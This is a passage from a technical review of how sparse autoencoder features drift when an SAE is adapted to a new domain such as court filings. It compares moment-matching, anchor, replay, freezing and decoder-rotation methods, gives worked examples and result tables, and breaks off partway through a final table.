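Even matching the complete joint distribution may not determine which feature is which. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina et al., 2026) studies maps that rearrange the points of a distribution but leave the distribution unchanged. For a Gaussian with mean μ, one such map sends every x to 2μ − x. Maps like this exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions. When several methods learned to turn upright digits into rotated ones by matching distributions alone,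 they turned a 7 into a different digit. SAE codes are mostly zeros, so their distribution isn't continuous in this sense, and maps that leave it exactly unchanged are probably rarer.

It doesn't help either to require that mapping a point from domain A to domain B and back returns it to where it started. *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (2017) shows that if two maps meet this requirement, they still meet it with a shuffle added before the first and its reverse added after the second.

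### Higher moments rule out most rotations

Matching higher moments does exclude many of the rotations that reconstruction error permits. Take two independent features with equal variance and rotate them by an angle θ, so that the first becomes

z′ = cos θ · z₁ + sin θ · z₂

The variance of z′ is the same at every angle, and its covariance with the other rotated feature is always zero. Neither reveals the rotation. The fourth moment does. Let κ be the excess kurtosis of each original feature, which is its fourth central moment divided by its squared variance, minus 3. Then

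excess kurtosis of z′ = κ (cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ)

A feature that fires on 1% of tokens at constant strength has an excess kurtosis of about 95. A 45-degree rotation lowers this to 47.5, so a penalty on fourth moments would strongly discourage the mixture. Independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, uses this drop in kurtosis to find the original components. The rotation would usually change the means of SAE features as well, since the features are never negative.

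At 90 degrees, however, the formula gives κ again. That rotation is the same as the exchange, except that one sign is reversed. Shrestha and colleagues explain that component analysis often cannot determine the order of the components and can recover each one only up to a separate transformation. Matching distributions then limits those transformations, but two components with the same distribution can still be swapped.

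Shrestha and colleagues prove that a single correctly paired example can remove the remaining ambiguity. Their theorem assumes a technical regularity condition and that each input coordinate affects a distinctive set of output coordinates. A random example then rules out every wrong ordering with probability one, because shuffling the coordinates moves almost every point. In practice, they use up to ten pairs for images of 128 by 128 pixels.

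Ruling out swapped features in a sparse code takes many tokens. If neither feature 4,217 nor feature 7,050 fires on a token, swapping them doesn't change that token's code, so the token provides no evidence about whether they were swapped. With 50 active features per token, a team would need at least 1,311 tokens for each of 65,536 features to fire once.

### Penalising correct usage

Matching activation statistics from web text penalises a feature for firing more often where its concept is more common, as with feature 4,217 earlier. Feature 7,050, which fires on mentions of a plaintiff, correctly fires five times as often in court filings as in web text. Matching its web-text rate would stop it firing on four of every five mentions in the filings.

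*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) proves a version of this objection for classifiers. It considers a classifier that makes no mistakes on the source domain and whose features have identical distributions in both domains. If a class makes up a larger share of the target domain than of the source, the classifier's error rate on the target must be at least the difference between the two shares. For mentions of plaintiffs, the difference is only 0.4% of tokens, but that is 80% of the mentions.

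Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, give a more general bound:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (√J_labels − √J_features)²

J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. J_labels compares how common the classes are in the two domains, and J_features compares the features. The bound applies when J_features is no larger than J_labels. In that case, if class frequencies differ between the domains, aligning the features more closely raises the minimum possible error.

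These results show what happens when matching succeeds. During SAE training, the penalty competes with the reconstruction error, which increases each time feature 7,050 doesn't fire on a mention of a plaintiff. λ affects how many of these mentions the feature misses.

The 2019 paper avoids the problem by requiring only that the ratio of target density to source density stay below a limit. The penalty could then be zero for a feature that fires up to, say, ten times as often in the target data as in the source, but such a loose limit would also permit large changes in meaning. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead reweight the source data to match the target's class frequencies. They estimate these frequencies without target labels, using the classifier's predictions on the target and its error rates on the source.

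Applied to feature 7,050, the calculation is simple. Suppose labelled web text shows that the feature fires on 90% of plaintiff mentions and on 0.02% of other tokens, and that it fires on 0.47% of tokens in filings. The true share of mentions is then

(0.47% − 0.02%) / (90% − 0.02%) ≈ 0.50%

The estimate holds only if the feature's error rates are the same in filings. It also requires labels for every concept, which an SAE with 65,536 features won't have.

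### How well the replies hold up

Computing the reference by running the old SAE on filings avoids the firing-rate objection without any labels, but it also preserves that SAE's mistakes. Ning and colleagues use a reference with the same advantage when training a language model. It comes from the same inputs, so a change of topic alone does not count as drift.

The exchange objection is also much weaker with a warm start. Halfway through a gradual exchange, features 4,217 and 7,050 would share one decoder direction midway between their old ones. If the old directions were perpendicular, that shared direction could reconstruct at most half the squared length of either feature's old contribution, so the loss would have to rise before it could fall again. This fits what Batra and colleagues found: warm-started features almost never moved to another number, even without a moment penalty.

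A warm start gives less protection against gradual replacement. Suppose that, out of every 100 times feature 4,217 fires on filings, 60 are on terminated contracts and 40 on dismissed claims. After retraining, the split is 10 to 90, but the feature fires as often and as strongly as before. Its mean, variance and higher moments are therefore unchanged, though its covariances with other features might reveal the change. This shift doesn't require the feature to swap positions with another one, and the loss may have fallen throughout if dismissals were harder to reconstruct.

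The penalty also leaves the decoder unprotected. It depends only on feature activations, which the encoder produces, so its gradient for every decoder direction is zero. Even if feature 4,217 fired on exactly the same tokens as before, its decoder direction could still change to reduce the remaining error on filings. The label and probe would still work, but steering with the feature would have a different effect.

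### Covariance matching with a frozen encoder

Without a direct test, the evidence on moment matching has to come from related experiments. In one, Lim, Kim and colleagues adapted dictionaries to new text by applying CORAL to the decoder while keeping the encoder frozen. They also tried subspace alignment, which aligns the main directions of variation in the old and new activations, and a plain principal component analysis (PCA) of the new activations.

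Most of this comparison used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of one of the model's feed-forward blocks from its input. The test text was HaluEval, a set of prompts that tend to induce false answers. An appendix adds one SAE, tested on FineWeb, a collection of web text more recent than the model's training data. Each cell below gives normalized comprehensiveness, where higher is better, followed by the absolute cross-entropy change, where lower is better:

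| Method | GPT-2 transcoder, HaluEval | Pythia-1.4B transcoder, HaluEval | Pythia-1.4B SAE, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.737 / 0.0473 | 1.021 / 0.0354 | 1.536 / 0.0216 |
| PCA | 0.910 / 0.0808 | 1.364 / 0.0581 | 0.978 / 0.1324 |
| Subspace alignment | 0.895 / 0.0415 | 0.544 / 0.0816 | 1.090 / 0.1301 |
| CORAL | 0.409 / 0.0580 | 1.305 / 0.1048 | 1.247 / 0.1722 |

CORAL nearly halved comprehensiveness on GPT-2 but raised it on Pythia, while subspace alignment raised it on GPT-2 and lowered it on Pythia. These transcoder scores are inconsistent and come from one random seed, so they don't show whether either method helps or harms comprehensiveness in general. But CORAL made the cross-entropy results worse in all three settings, and for the SAE the change was eight times as large as with no adaptation. PCA replaces the dictionary with a few dense directions, so its scores aren't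 strictly comparable with the others.

In another test in the paper, the researchers rotated the GPT-2 transcoder's dictionary into the 32 directions in which the new activations were largest. The distance between the two subspaces fell from 7.63 to zero, but comprehensiveness also fell, from 0.74 to 0.44. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so the rotated dictionary could no longer represent most of them. For the GPT-2 SAE, a similar rotation into 512 directions raised comprehensiveness from 1.134 to 1.303 on the same kind of prompts. Perfect alignment can accompany either better or worse explanations, depending partly on what the alignment leaves out.

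These experiments address the question only indirectly. Because the encoder was frozen, every feature fired exactly as before, so CORAL must have matched statistics of the model's activations rather than of the features. It was also applied as a single transformation, not as a penalty during training. The results show that matching covariances can damage a decoder, but not what a penalty on feature activations would do.

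### An audit of coupled autoencoders

Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues (2026) tested feature statistics more directly in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. They trained separate BatchTopK SAEs for different vision models on the same photographs and tried to make each feature number stand for the same concept in every SAE. One of their penalties compares the whole distribution of a feature's activations in one SAE with that of the same-numbered feature in another. This penalty is equivalent to a one-dimensional maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) for each feature, so it is stricter than matching a few moments.

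They compared this with a paired penalty, which pulls together the two SAEs' codes for the same photograph. Some runs also included "translation" penalties, which penalize errors in predicting one model's activations by passing the other model's SAE code through the first model's SAE decoder. To measure consistency, they built probes and other interventions on one SAE's features and applied them to the features with the same numbers in the other SAE.

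| Penalties added to reconstruction | Quality of each SAE | Consistency between SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.913 | 0.000 |
| Feature distributions | 0.905 | 0.000 |
| Paired codes | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| Feature and translation distributions | 0.893 | 0.000 |
| Paired codes and paired translations | 0.836 | 0.619 |
| Both distributional penalties, plus pairs for 1 photograph in 1,000 | 0.893 | 0.795 |

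Matching distributions produced no usable correspondence between the features. It also failed with SAEs for CLIP's image and text encoders, where the distributional penalties scored 0.000 and adding a few pairs raised the score to 0.554. The zeros slightly overstate the failure, because the benchmark sets some component scores to zero when a transferred probe's accuracy is below about 10%.

On synthetic data, by contrast, matching feature distributions gave a consistency of 0.99. Dhimoila and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the data. That explanation seems incomplete, since the synthetic concepts all had the same firing distribution, so exchanging two of them should not have affected how well the distributions matched.

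Poor optimisation may also explain some of the failure on real data. SAEs trained with paired penalties ended up with lower distributional losses than SAEs trained to minimise those losses, so the distributional runs had not found the best available match. A better optimiser might have improved their results somewhat. The tables also include no run that used the few pairs alone, so it isn't clear how much the distributional penalties contributed to the score of 0.795.

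The bigger difference from domain adaptation is that these SAEs began without a shared feature numbering, so the penalty had to create a correspondence. A warm-started SAE already has one, and keeping it is easier. The audit is therefore strong evidence that feature statistics don't identify concepts, but weaker evidence that features would drift under a moment penalty after a warm start.

Pairs are also much easier to obtain when retraining an SAE than when adapting a classifier. Classifier researchers match distributions because they rarely have a corresponding webcam picture for each product photograph. The legal-technology team can run both the old and new SAE on the same court filing and compare their codes token by token.

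### Comparing penalties in CLIP

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* makes such comparisons for each image, but its method, SAE-FT, retrains CLIP and keeps the SAE frozen. It therefore limits usage shift, not feature drift. Let Δr be the change in CLIP's representation of an image during fine-tuning, and Δs the change in its SAE code. Every version of SAE-FT penalises ‖Δr − W_dec Δs‖², the part of the change that the dictionary can't express. The versions differ in what they add:

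- The sparse penalty is the sum of the absolute changes in feature activations.
- The addition penalty applies only to features that were inactive in the original model. The SAE keeps exactly 16 features per image, so discouraging new features also discourages the loss of old ones, while their strengths remain free to change.
- The Wasserstein penalty treats each code as a set of weights placed on the decoder directions, scaled to add up to 1. It measures the cheapest way to turn the old weights into the new ones, where moving weight from direction i to direction j costs 1 − cos(d_i, d_j).

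The Wasserstein penalty compares two codes for one image, so despite its name it doesn't match a feature's distribution over a dataset. The penalty is smaller when weight moves between similar features. If the directions for "schooner" and "pirate ship" had a cosine of 0.8, the penalty for moving weight between them would be a fifth as large as for moving it to a perpendicular direction.

After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all three versions had similar accuracy on ImageNet itself. On four variants of the dataset, such as sketches of the same objects, the sparse and Wasserstein penalties had lower average accuracy than the addition penalty, which averaged 64.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 59.1%. A penalty on ‖Δr‖², which uses no SAE, reached 64.5%, so nearly all the gain came from keeping the representations close to the originals.

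The two methods differed more in which features CLIP used. With the simple penalty, the old and new representations had a similarity of 1.00 on centred kernel alignment, which compares whole sets of representations. But the feature overlap with the original model was only 0.67, compared with 0.78 for SAE-FT. The active features therefore changed substantially even though the overall geometry stayed nearly the same.

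*SAE-FD* (2026) applies the same approach to language models that learn a series of tasks. It stores activations from earlier tasks and penalises changes in the overall direction of their feature vectors. Because that measure ignores length, a second penalty discourages changes in the strength of previously active features, while leaving inactive features free for new tasks. SAE-FT does nearly the opposite, discouraging new features and letting old ones change in strength. A team that wants to keep feature 4,217 stable while unused features learn legal concepts would need a penalty closer to *SAE-FD*'s, but applied when training the SAE itself.

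## Do penalties on weights or individual activations hold features in place?

An anchor penalty raises the loss when an SAE's weights, or its activations on given inputs, move away from their old values. Unlike a moment penalty, it compares each feature with its own earlier state, so two features can't swap meanings without raising the loss. No published experiment appears to have used an anchor penalty while retraining an SAE on a new domain. The closest evidence comes from SAEs trained several times on similar text, and from language models fine-tuned with a frozen SAE as a reference. Replay, which serves the same purpose, has had a limited direct test.

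### Distance from the old weights

The simplest anchor is the squared distance from the old weights:

D = Σ_i (‖w_i − w_i^old‖² + ‖d_i − d_i^old‖²)

where w_i is feature i's encoder row and d_i its decoder direction. The team needs a copy of the old SAE but no source text. The penalty also covers the decoder, which a moment penalty leaves free. Lim, Kim and colleagues include a term that preserves the old dictionary in their Geometry-Adaptive Explainer.

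This penalty treats all movement alike, whether or not it matters. *Adaptive Online Incremental Learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) warns that a plain squared penalty can stop a network from learning features specific to the new data. The penalty can also miss drift, because two equal movements can have very different effects.

Suppose features 4,217 and 7,050 each fire when their pre-activation exceeds 3. Feature 4,217 has a pre-activation of 5 on terminated contracts and 1.5 on dismissed claims. Retraining moves its encoder row by 0.1 in a direction along which activations have a component of 20 for dismissed claims and 0 for terminated contracts. Its pre-activation on dismissed claims rises by 0.1 × 20 = 2, to 3.5, so it now fires on them too. Feature 7,050's encoder row also moves by 0.1, but in a direction along which no activation has a component above 1, so its pre-activation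 on a mention of the plaintiff rises from 5 to at most 5.1.

| Penalty | Feature 4,217, on a dismissal | Feature 7,050, on a plaintiff mention |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between encoder rows | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Squared change in pre-activation | 4 | At most 0.01 |
| Squared change in activation | 12.25 | At most 0.01 |

An SAE's encoder and decoder may also need different penalty strengths. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) briefly fine-tuned four SAEs to preserve the language model's output as well as its activations. The decoder directions turned more than the encoder rows in three of the SAEs and less in the fourth. In a separate test, a rank-2 update to an SAE's weights still gave more than half of the improvement in cross-entropy loss. Such an update can move the encoder rows only within the same two directions, so much of the gain may come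 from a correction shared by many features. A team could allow that correction while penalising other movement. Karvonen changed the training objective, not the domain, so adapting to court filings might need a more complex update.

### Weighting by importance

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced, penalises movement more in weights that mattered for the old task:

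D = Σ_k F_k (θ_k − θ_k^old)²

Here θ_k is a weight and F_k is its importance, usually estimated from the average squared gradient on old data. The team must store each weight's old value and importance. An SAE with 65,536 features and 2,304-dimensional inputs has about 302 million weights, so storing both takes 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

For the decoder, importance has a simple form. If the old direction already minimises the error on web text and nothing else changes, moving it raises that error by

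E[z_i²] ‖d_i − d_i^old‖²

The natural importance of a feature is therefore its mean squared activation on web text. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens gets 50 times the importance of one that fires equally strongly on one token in 5,000. For the same penalty, the rare feature's direction can move about seven times as far. EWC protects the SAE's average fit to web text but does little for rare features unless the team raises their importance by hand.

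In the encoder, a row has a gradient only on tokens where its feature fires, so its importance reflects only those tokens. In the example, feature 4,217 originally fires on terminated contracts, whose activations have no component in the direction the row moves. If that direction is one of the activation's coordinates, the weight on that coordinate has zero importance, and EWC adds no penalty when the feature starts firing on dismissals.

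### Matching activations input by input

Distillation, in this setting, trains the new SAE to reproduce the old SAE's activations:

D = E‖z_new(x) − z_old(x)‖²

A penalty on individual activations compares a feature's activations in the old and adapted SAEs when both receive the same activation vector x, from web text, court filings or both. This penalty detects the gradual replacement that moments can miss. If a feature starts firing on dismissals as it stops firing on terminated contracts, the two changes can cancel out in its moments, but both add to this penalty. Like a moment penalty that uses the old SAE as its reference, it also preserves that SAE's mistakes on filings.

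Matching pre-activations instead of activations gives an earlier warning. If feature 4,217's score on dismissals rises from 1.5 to 2.9, its activation is still zero, but the change in pre-activation is already 1.4. Neither version constrains the decoder. To do that as well, the team can match each feature's whole contribution to the reconstruction:

D = E Σ_i ‖z_i d_i − z_i^old d_i^old‖²

Matching pre-activations on web text doesn't require keeping the text. If a feature's encoder row changes by Δw and its offset by Δb, its pre-activation changes by Δw · x + Δb. The average square of that change is

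Δwᵀ M Δw + 2 Δb (Δw · x̄) + Δb², where M = E[xxᵀ]

The team needs only the mean activation x̄ and the matrix M, which takes 21 megabytes for 2,304 dimensions. The penalty is still on weights, but it is larger for changes in directions where activations are large. Its weakness is that it averages over all tokens, so a large change on a rare kind of passage may add little to the penalty.

The same reasoning applies when the model changes and the SAE doesn't. Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on a series of tasks and fitted a new SAE after each one. If the same features stay active, a shift δ in the classifier's activations changes the SAE's code by Jδ, where J contains the encoder rows of the active features, so a shift perpendicular to all those rows leaves the code unchanged,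 however large it is. Their method penalises only shifts in the directions that change the code most, and it no longer needs the SAE once it has those directions.

They also tested matching codes directly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a pretrained classifier ended with 31.6% accuracy when they matched codes on the latest stored images. Adding replay raised this to 71.0%, and keeping reference codes from every earlier task raised it to 78.5%. The best conventional replay method reached about 64%. Part of replay's benefit came from giving the classifier labelled examples of old classes, which has no equivalent in an SAE.

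### Replay

Replay mixes source text into the training data. If a share ρ of the tokens comes from web text, the loss is

L = (1 − ρ) L_target + ρ L_source

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes replay as the most widely used defence against forgetting in language models. It also cites a result by Kotha and Liang that replaying general text can improve performance on the target task. In *Forget About It* (2025), however, when a model trained on mathematics went on to learn law, raising the share of replayed mathematics to 10% of tokens preserved more mathematics but lowered accuracy on law.

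In a brief direct test of replay on SAEs, Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned their SAE with different mixtures of general text and UN debates and for different numbers of steps. None of these runs matched the combination of general and target EV they got by freezing the old SAE and training extra features. They measured only EV, so the comparison doesn't show how many features kept their meaning. Replay also acts through reconstruction error, and Gupte and colleagues found that reconstruction can recover while probes on a few features remain worse.

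How much replay protects a feature depends on how often it fires in the replayed text. With 10% replay, feature 4,217 fires about 2 times on web text and 450 times on filings in 100,000 training tokens. In the earlier example, 80% of its firings on filings were on dismissals, and its new decoder direction had a cosine of 0.24 with the old one. Replay at 10% raises that cosine only to 0.25, and replay at 50% raises it to 0.29.

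Choosing which text to replay works better than replaying more of it. If the team selects web passages about terminated contracts until those passages account for half of the feature's firings, the cosine rises to 0.83. This may explain why replay didn't protect every feature in the experiment by Bricken and colleagues, even though 99% of the data was old.

### Freezing a core of features

Freezing weights is equivalent to putting an infinitely strong penalty on changing them. If the entire encoder is frozen, including its offsets and thresholds, every feature fires exactly as before on any given activation vector. Freezing only some encoder rows gives less protection in a TopK SAE, because other features can still displace a frozen one from the top k.

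Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, carried a core of features from one training run to the next. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, and each must reconstruct the activations without help from the larger ones. This encourages broad features in the smallest dictionary and specific ones in the rest. After each run, the researchers scored the core and the smallest dictionary by

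score of feature i = |z_i (g · d_i)|

where g is the gradient of the language model's next-token loss with respect to the activation, and d_i has length one. They took each feature's 99th-percentile score over many tokens and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total. The next run started with those features' encoder directions frozen and everything else reset, including their offsets and decoder directions.

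After seven cycles on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 197 of the dictionary's roughly 65,000 features had survived both of the last two selections. A new SAE given this core kept using it throughout training, whereas one given 197 random directions almost stopped using them. SAEs built around the core at six sparsity levels did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, particularly for feature absorption, but the features of the sparsest ones were harder to explain.

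The experiment tested stability across training cycles and sparsity levels, not across domains. Martin-Linares and Ling acknowledge that a core feature's threshold, firing rate and contribution to the reconstruction can still change. The selection also favours features that strongly affect the model's predictions, so it could easily omit a rare legal concept.

For adaptation, a team could choose as its core every feature with a label or probe in use, and also freeze those features' offsets, thresholds and decoder directions. It could also exempt the core from the TopK competition, as Martin-Linares and Ling did in their main experiments. Feature 4,217 would then keep exactly the same activations and steering direction, including any existing errors on filings.

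### Regularisation that makes training more repeatable

Other SAE methods promise stability without using the old SAE at all. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalised the size of the weights:

D = ‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²

They held decoder directions to length one, so in practice the penalty acted on the encoder. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of live features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most features died, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 at k = 40. Since 35% of those is about 600, compared with at most 330 without the penalty, the number of repeatable features grew far less than their share did. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller effective dictionary, but they did not test a smaller SAE without the penalty.

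Steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. However, the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features, for which the researchers had no valid explanation. If steering had failed for all of those, the success rate with the penalty would be 8.0%.

This experiment tested stability across seeds, not adaptation to a new domain. During adaptation, the penalty could do harm because it pulls weights towards zero instead of towards their old values. If a feature never fires on court filings, ordinary retraining doesn't change its encoder row, but the penalty would keep shrinking it. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a geometric constraint on the SAE makes features more stable across seeds, with no dead features, but it doesn't test new domains either.

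In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) changed the training text instead of the loss. They replaced 30% of tokens with an ellipsis before running the language model, then trained the SAE on the resulting activations. They aimed to separate concepts that usually occur together, so that specific features would be less likely to absorb general ones.

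They tested the SAEs with probes on eight out-of-distribution datasets. At an L0 of 20, masking improved the average score by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma 2 2B, though probes on the raw activations still did better. For Pythia, explained variance fell from 72.2% to 71.3% at an L0 of 20 but rose slightly at an L0 of 160. The SAEs stayed frozen in these cross-domain tests, so the results suggest that masking could reduce the need for retraining, but not that it would prevent drift during retraining.

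Masking might still help a team that does retrain. An L1 penalty can favour mixing two features if they fire together on more than about 41% of the inputs where either fires. Suppose "termination" and "misconduct" always appear together in filings, and each feature depends on one word. Masking 30% of tokens lowers that share from 100% to 54%, which is still above the threshold. Masking 50% lowers it to 33%, but in the Pythia experiments that much masking reduced EV to 69.5%.

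### Penalties from language-model training

*SAE-FD* and the method of Ning and colleagues use feature-level anchors in the way a team might want for an SAE, but they train the language model and keep the SAE frozen. The two penalties in *SAE-FD* add up to

D = 1 − cos(a, a^old) + average over previously active features of (a_i − a_i^old)²

where a is the vector of gated encoder outputs before negative values become zero. Using these values gives inactive features a gradient too. Operating on features worked better than matching raw activations. With the Mistral 7B model, scores on earlier tasks fell by 1.47 points after later training, compared with 3.33 points for raw matching.

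The paper also adjusts the penalty's weight during training. To make the penalty a share ρ of the total loss, it aims for

λ = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (task loss / D)

With ρ at 15%, scores on earlier tasks fell by 0.46 points in Llama 2 7B, compared with 2.38 points at a fixed λ of 1. This rule could suit an SAE because its reconstruction error and anchor penalty are on different scales. However, D is zero at the start of a warm-started run, so the team would need to cap λ.

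Ning and colleagues allow each feature some free movement. In the version that stores old activations, the penalty is the average over features and tokens of

max(0, |a_i − a_i^old| − σ_i)² / σ_i²

Here a_i is the feature's pre-activation and σ_i is its standard deviation on the stored text. If σ_i is 1 for both features in the earlier example, feature 4,217's shift of 2 incurs a penalty of (2 − 1)² = 1 and feature 7,050's shift of 0.1 incurs none. A second version stores no old data and protects the features that the current task uses little. Both versions also include a "guide" loss, which pushes the features that the task uses heavily to change by at least a minimum amount.

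The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B on TRACE, a sequence of eight varied tasks, and MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks. Retention is the average share of a task's initial score that remained at the end.

| Method | Stored per task | TRACE score | TRACE retention | MedCL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 0.379 | 0.693 | 0.482 |
| EWC | 6.5 GB | 0.524 | 0.896 | 0.477 |
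| Ning and colleagues, no old data | 197 KB | 0.539 | 0.932 | 0.501 |
| *SAE-FD* | 1.4 GB | 0.565 | 0.956 | 0.519 |
| Ning and colleagues, stored activations | 1.4 GB | 0.559 | 0.970 | 0.620 |

On TRACE, EWC and the version without old data differed by no more than the variation between seeds, and so did the two methods that stored activations. The advantage on MedCL was much larger.

Ning and colleagues attribute EWC's weakness to neurons that serve many concepts at once. By their measure, protecting the neurons important to one task constrained a second task's features 91–96% as much as the first task's. Protecting SAE features instead reduced this to 43–61%. This argument doesn't apply to retraining an SAE, because each encoder row and decoder direction belongs to a single feature. A weight penalty can therefore protect one feature without restricting another, so EWC's poor results in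 language models are weak evidence about how well weight anchors would work in SAEs.

The tolerance for small changes and the use of pre-activations do carry over, but the version without old data would probably protect the wrong features. In an SAE, features that fire often on filings, such as feature 4,217, are at greater risk. This version would protect them less, and the guide loss could even require them to change.

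Neither method's loss includes a term for the decoder, so a team retraining an SAE with either loss would need to add one.

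## Can feature directions be adapted while the activations stay fixed?

Freezing an SAE's encoder keeps its labels and probes valid, and the decoder can still change to suit the new domain. The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), by Lim, Kim and colleagues, replaces all the decoder directions in a single calculation, using about 2,048 unlabelled activations from the target domain and no gradient descent. It works on both SAEs and transcoders.

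### The faithfulness gap

GAE rests on the idea that a change of domain turns the directions in which a model's activations are largest. A domain's second-moment matrix is

M = E[xxᵀ]

Each eigenvalue λ_i of M is the average squared size of the activations along the matching eigenvector. The active subspace is spanned by the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The corresponding subspace for the dictionary is spanned by its r leading left singular vectors, along which the decoder directions have the largest total squared projections.

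If Π_target and Π_dec are the matrices that project onto these two subspaces, the faithfulness gap is

Δ = ‖Π_target − Π_dec‖

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If θ₁ to θ_r are the angles between the subspaces, then Δ² = 2 Σ sin² θ_i, so the gap runs from 0 to √(2r).

Suppose activations have two dimensions and r is 1. On web text, the average squared component is 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, so the active subspace is the horizontal line. On court filings, the same pattern is rotated 30 degrees. If the dictionary's main direction is still horizontal, the gap is √2 × sin 30°, or 0.71, out of a maximum of 1.41.

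### Two bounds

For a dictionary whose subspace matches the active subspace of its source domain, the gap obeys

Δ ≤ 2 ‖M_target − M_source‖ / (λ_r − λ_{r+1})

with the eigenvalues taken from M_source. The numerator is the second-moment shift, and the denominator is called the eigengap. If the activations form a long, thin cloud, its long axis turns only when the cloud changes a lot. If the cloud is nearly round, a small change can turn the axis by any angle. (The paper also states this bound with √2 in place of 2, but that constant is too small. If the second moments along two axes go from 1 and 0 to 0.49 and 0.51, the gap is 1.41 and the smaller constant allows only 1.02.)

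A large second-moment shift can occur without creating a gap. If the two averages in the example rose from 9 and 1 to 20 and 2 without any turning, the active subspace would still be the horizontal line. Gupte and colleagues likewise point out that more variance alone doesn't make their linear autoencoder's dictionary stale.

The other bound gives the cost of a gap. Define the projection loss as the average squared length that activations lose when they are projected onto a subspace. The dictionary's excess loss over the best possible r-dimensional subspace satisfies

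(λ_r − λ_{r+1})/2 · Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ (λ_1 − λ_d)/2 · Δ²

this time with the eigenvalues of M_target. A misaligned subspace misses part of the strongest directions and covers an equal amount of weaker ones. The cheapest such exchange swaps direction r for direction r + 1, and the most expensive swaps the strongest direction for the weakest. In two dimensions the bounds coincide, and the excess loss in the example is (9 − 1)/2 × 0.5 = 2, on top of an unavoidable loss of 1. Gupte and colleagues derive the same pair of bounds.

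Both results describe a projection onto r dimensions, but an SAE doesn't reconstruct activations that way. The dictionaries in these experiments have 32 times as many directions as the activations have dimensions, so they can normally span the whole space, and most of an SAE's error comes from which features fire and how strongly. Lim, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that projection loss alone doesn't bound the cross-entropy change, and add a separate term for the difference between the projection and the sparse reconstruction.

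### The algorithm

1. Run the frozen encoder on the target activations and store the codes z. Estimate M_target and find its top r eigenvectors, U_target.
2. Rotate the old dictionary into the new active subspace.
3. Refit the decoder to the target activations by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the weights.
4. Mix the results of the two previous steps.

The rotated dictionary is

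W̃ = U_target T U_decᵀ W_dec

The formula first applies U_decᵀ, which expresses each old decoder direction in the r main directions of the dictionary and discards the rest. T is an r × r rotation, possibly with a reflection, and U_target places the result in the new active subspace. Every choice of T closes the gap completely, so GAE uses the one that leaves W̃ closest to the old dictionary. Finding it is an orthogonal Procrustes problem, which a singular value decomposition solves exactly.

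In the two-dimensional example, suppose feature 4,217 ("contract termination") has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and feature 7,050 ("plaintiff") has the direction (0.8, −0.6), so their cosine is 0.28. The dictionary's main direction is horizontal. Projecting both features onto it gives each the vector (0.8, 0), and rotating that by 30 degrees gives (0.69, 0.40). The dictionary is now perfectly aligned, but the two features have the same direction. Keeping more dimensions (a larger r) discards less, and the rotation preserves the angles between the projected features.

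The refit minimises

average of ‖x − Wz − b‖² + λ_geom ‖(I − Π_target)W‖² + λ_pres ‖W − W̃‖²

Because the codes are fixed, adapting the feature directions has an exact solution. The λ_geom term penalises any part of a decoder direction outside the active subspace. The λ_pres term preserves the rotated dictionary, so it doesn't anchor the directions to the original one.

The final decoder is αW̃ + (1 − α)W_refit. The mixture is meant to limit overfitting when target data is scarce, but the researchers tried only α = 0 and α = 1, so every reported result uses only the refit or only the rotation. All three GPT-2 SAE results and one of the three Pythia results use the rotation.

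### Results

The main experiments used GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B with three kinds of target text: newer web pages (FineWeb), company financial filings (Edgar), and adversarial prompts (HaluEval). They compared GAE with several trained alternatives. The "fine-tuned" SAE starts from the original SAE's weights and trains on target activations, the "retrained" SAE starts from random weights, and SAEBoost adds a second SAE trained on the first one's errors.

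GAE took 0.5 seconds on GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds on Pythia, not counting the search for good settings. Fine-tuning used 5 million tokens and took about 2 and 12 minutes. Retraining and SAEBoost each used 100 million tokens and took about 39 minutes and 4 hours.

Each cell below gives an SAE's normalized comprehensiveness (higher is better) and absolute cross-entropy change (lower is better).

| Method | GPT-2, new web text | GPT-2, filings | GPT-2, adversarial | Pythia, new web text | Pythia, filings | Pythia, adversarial |
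|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.796 / 0.0185 | 0.667 / 0.0089 | 1.134 / 0.0406 | 1.536 / 0.0216 | 1.690 / 0.0170 | 1.425 / 0.0252 |
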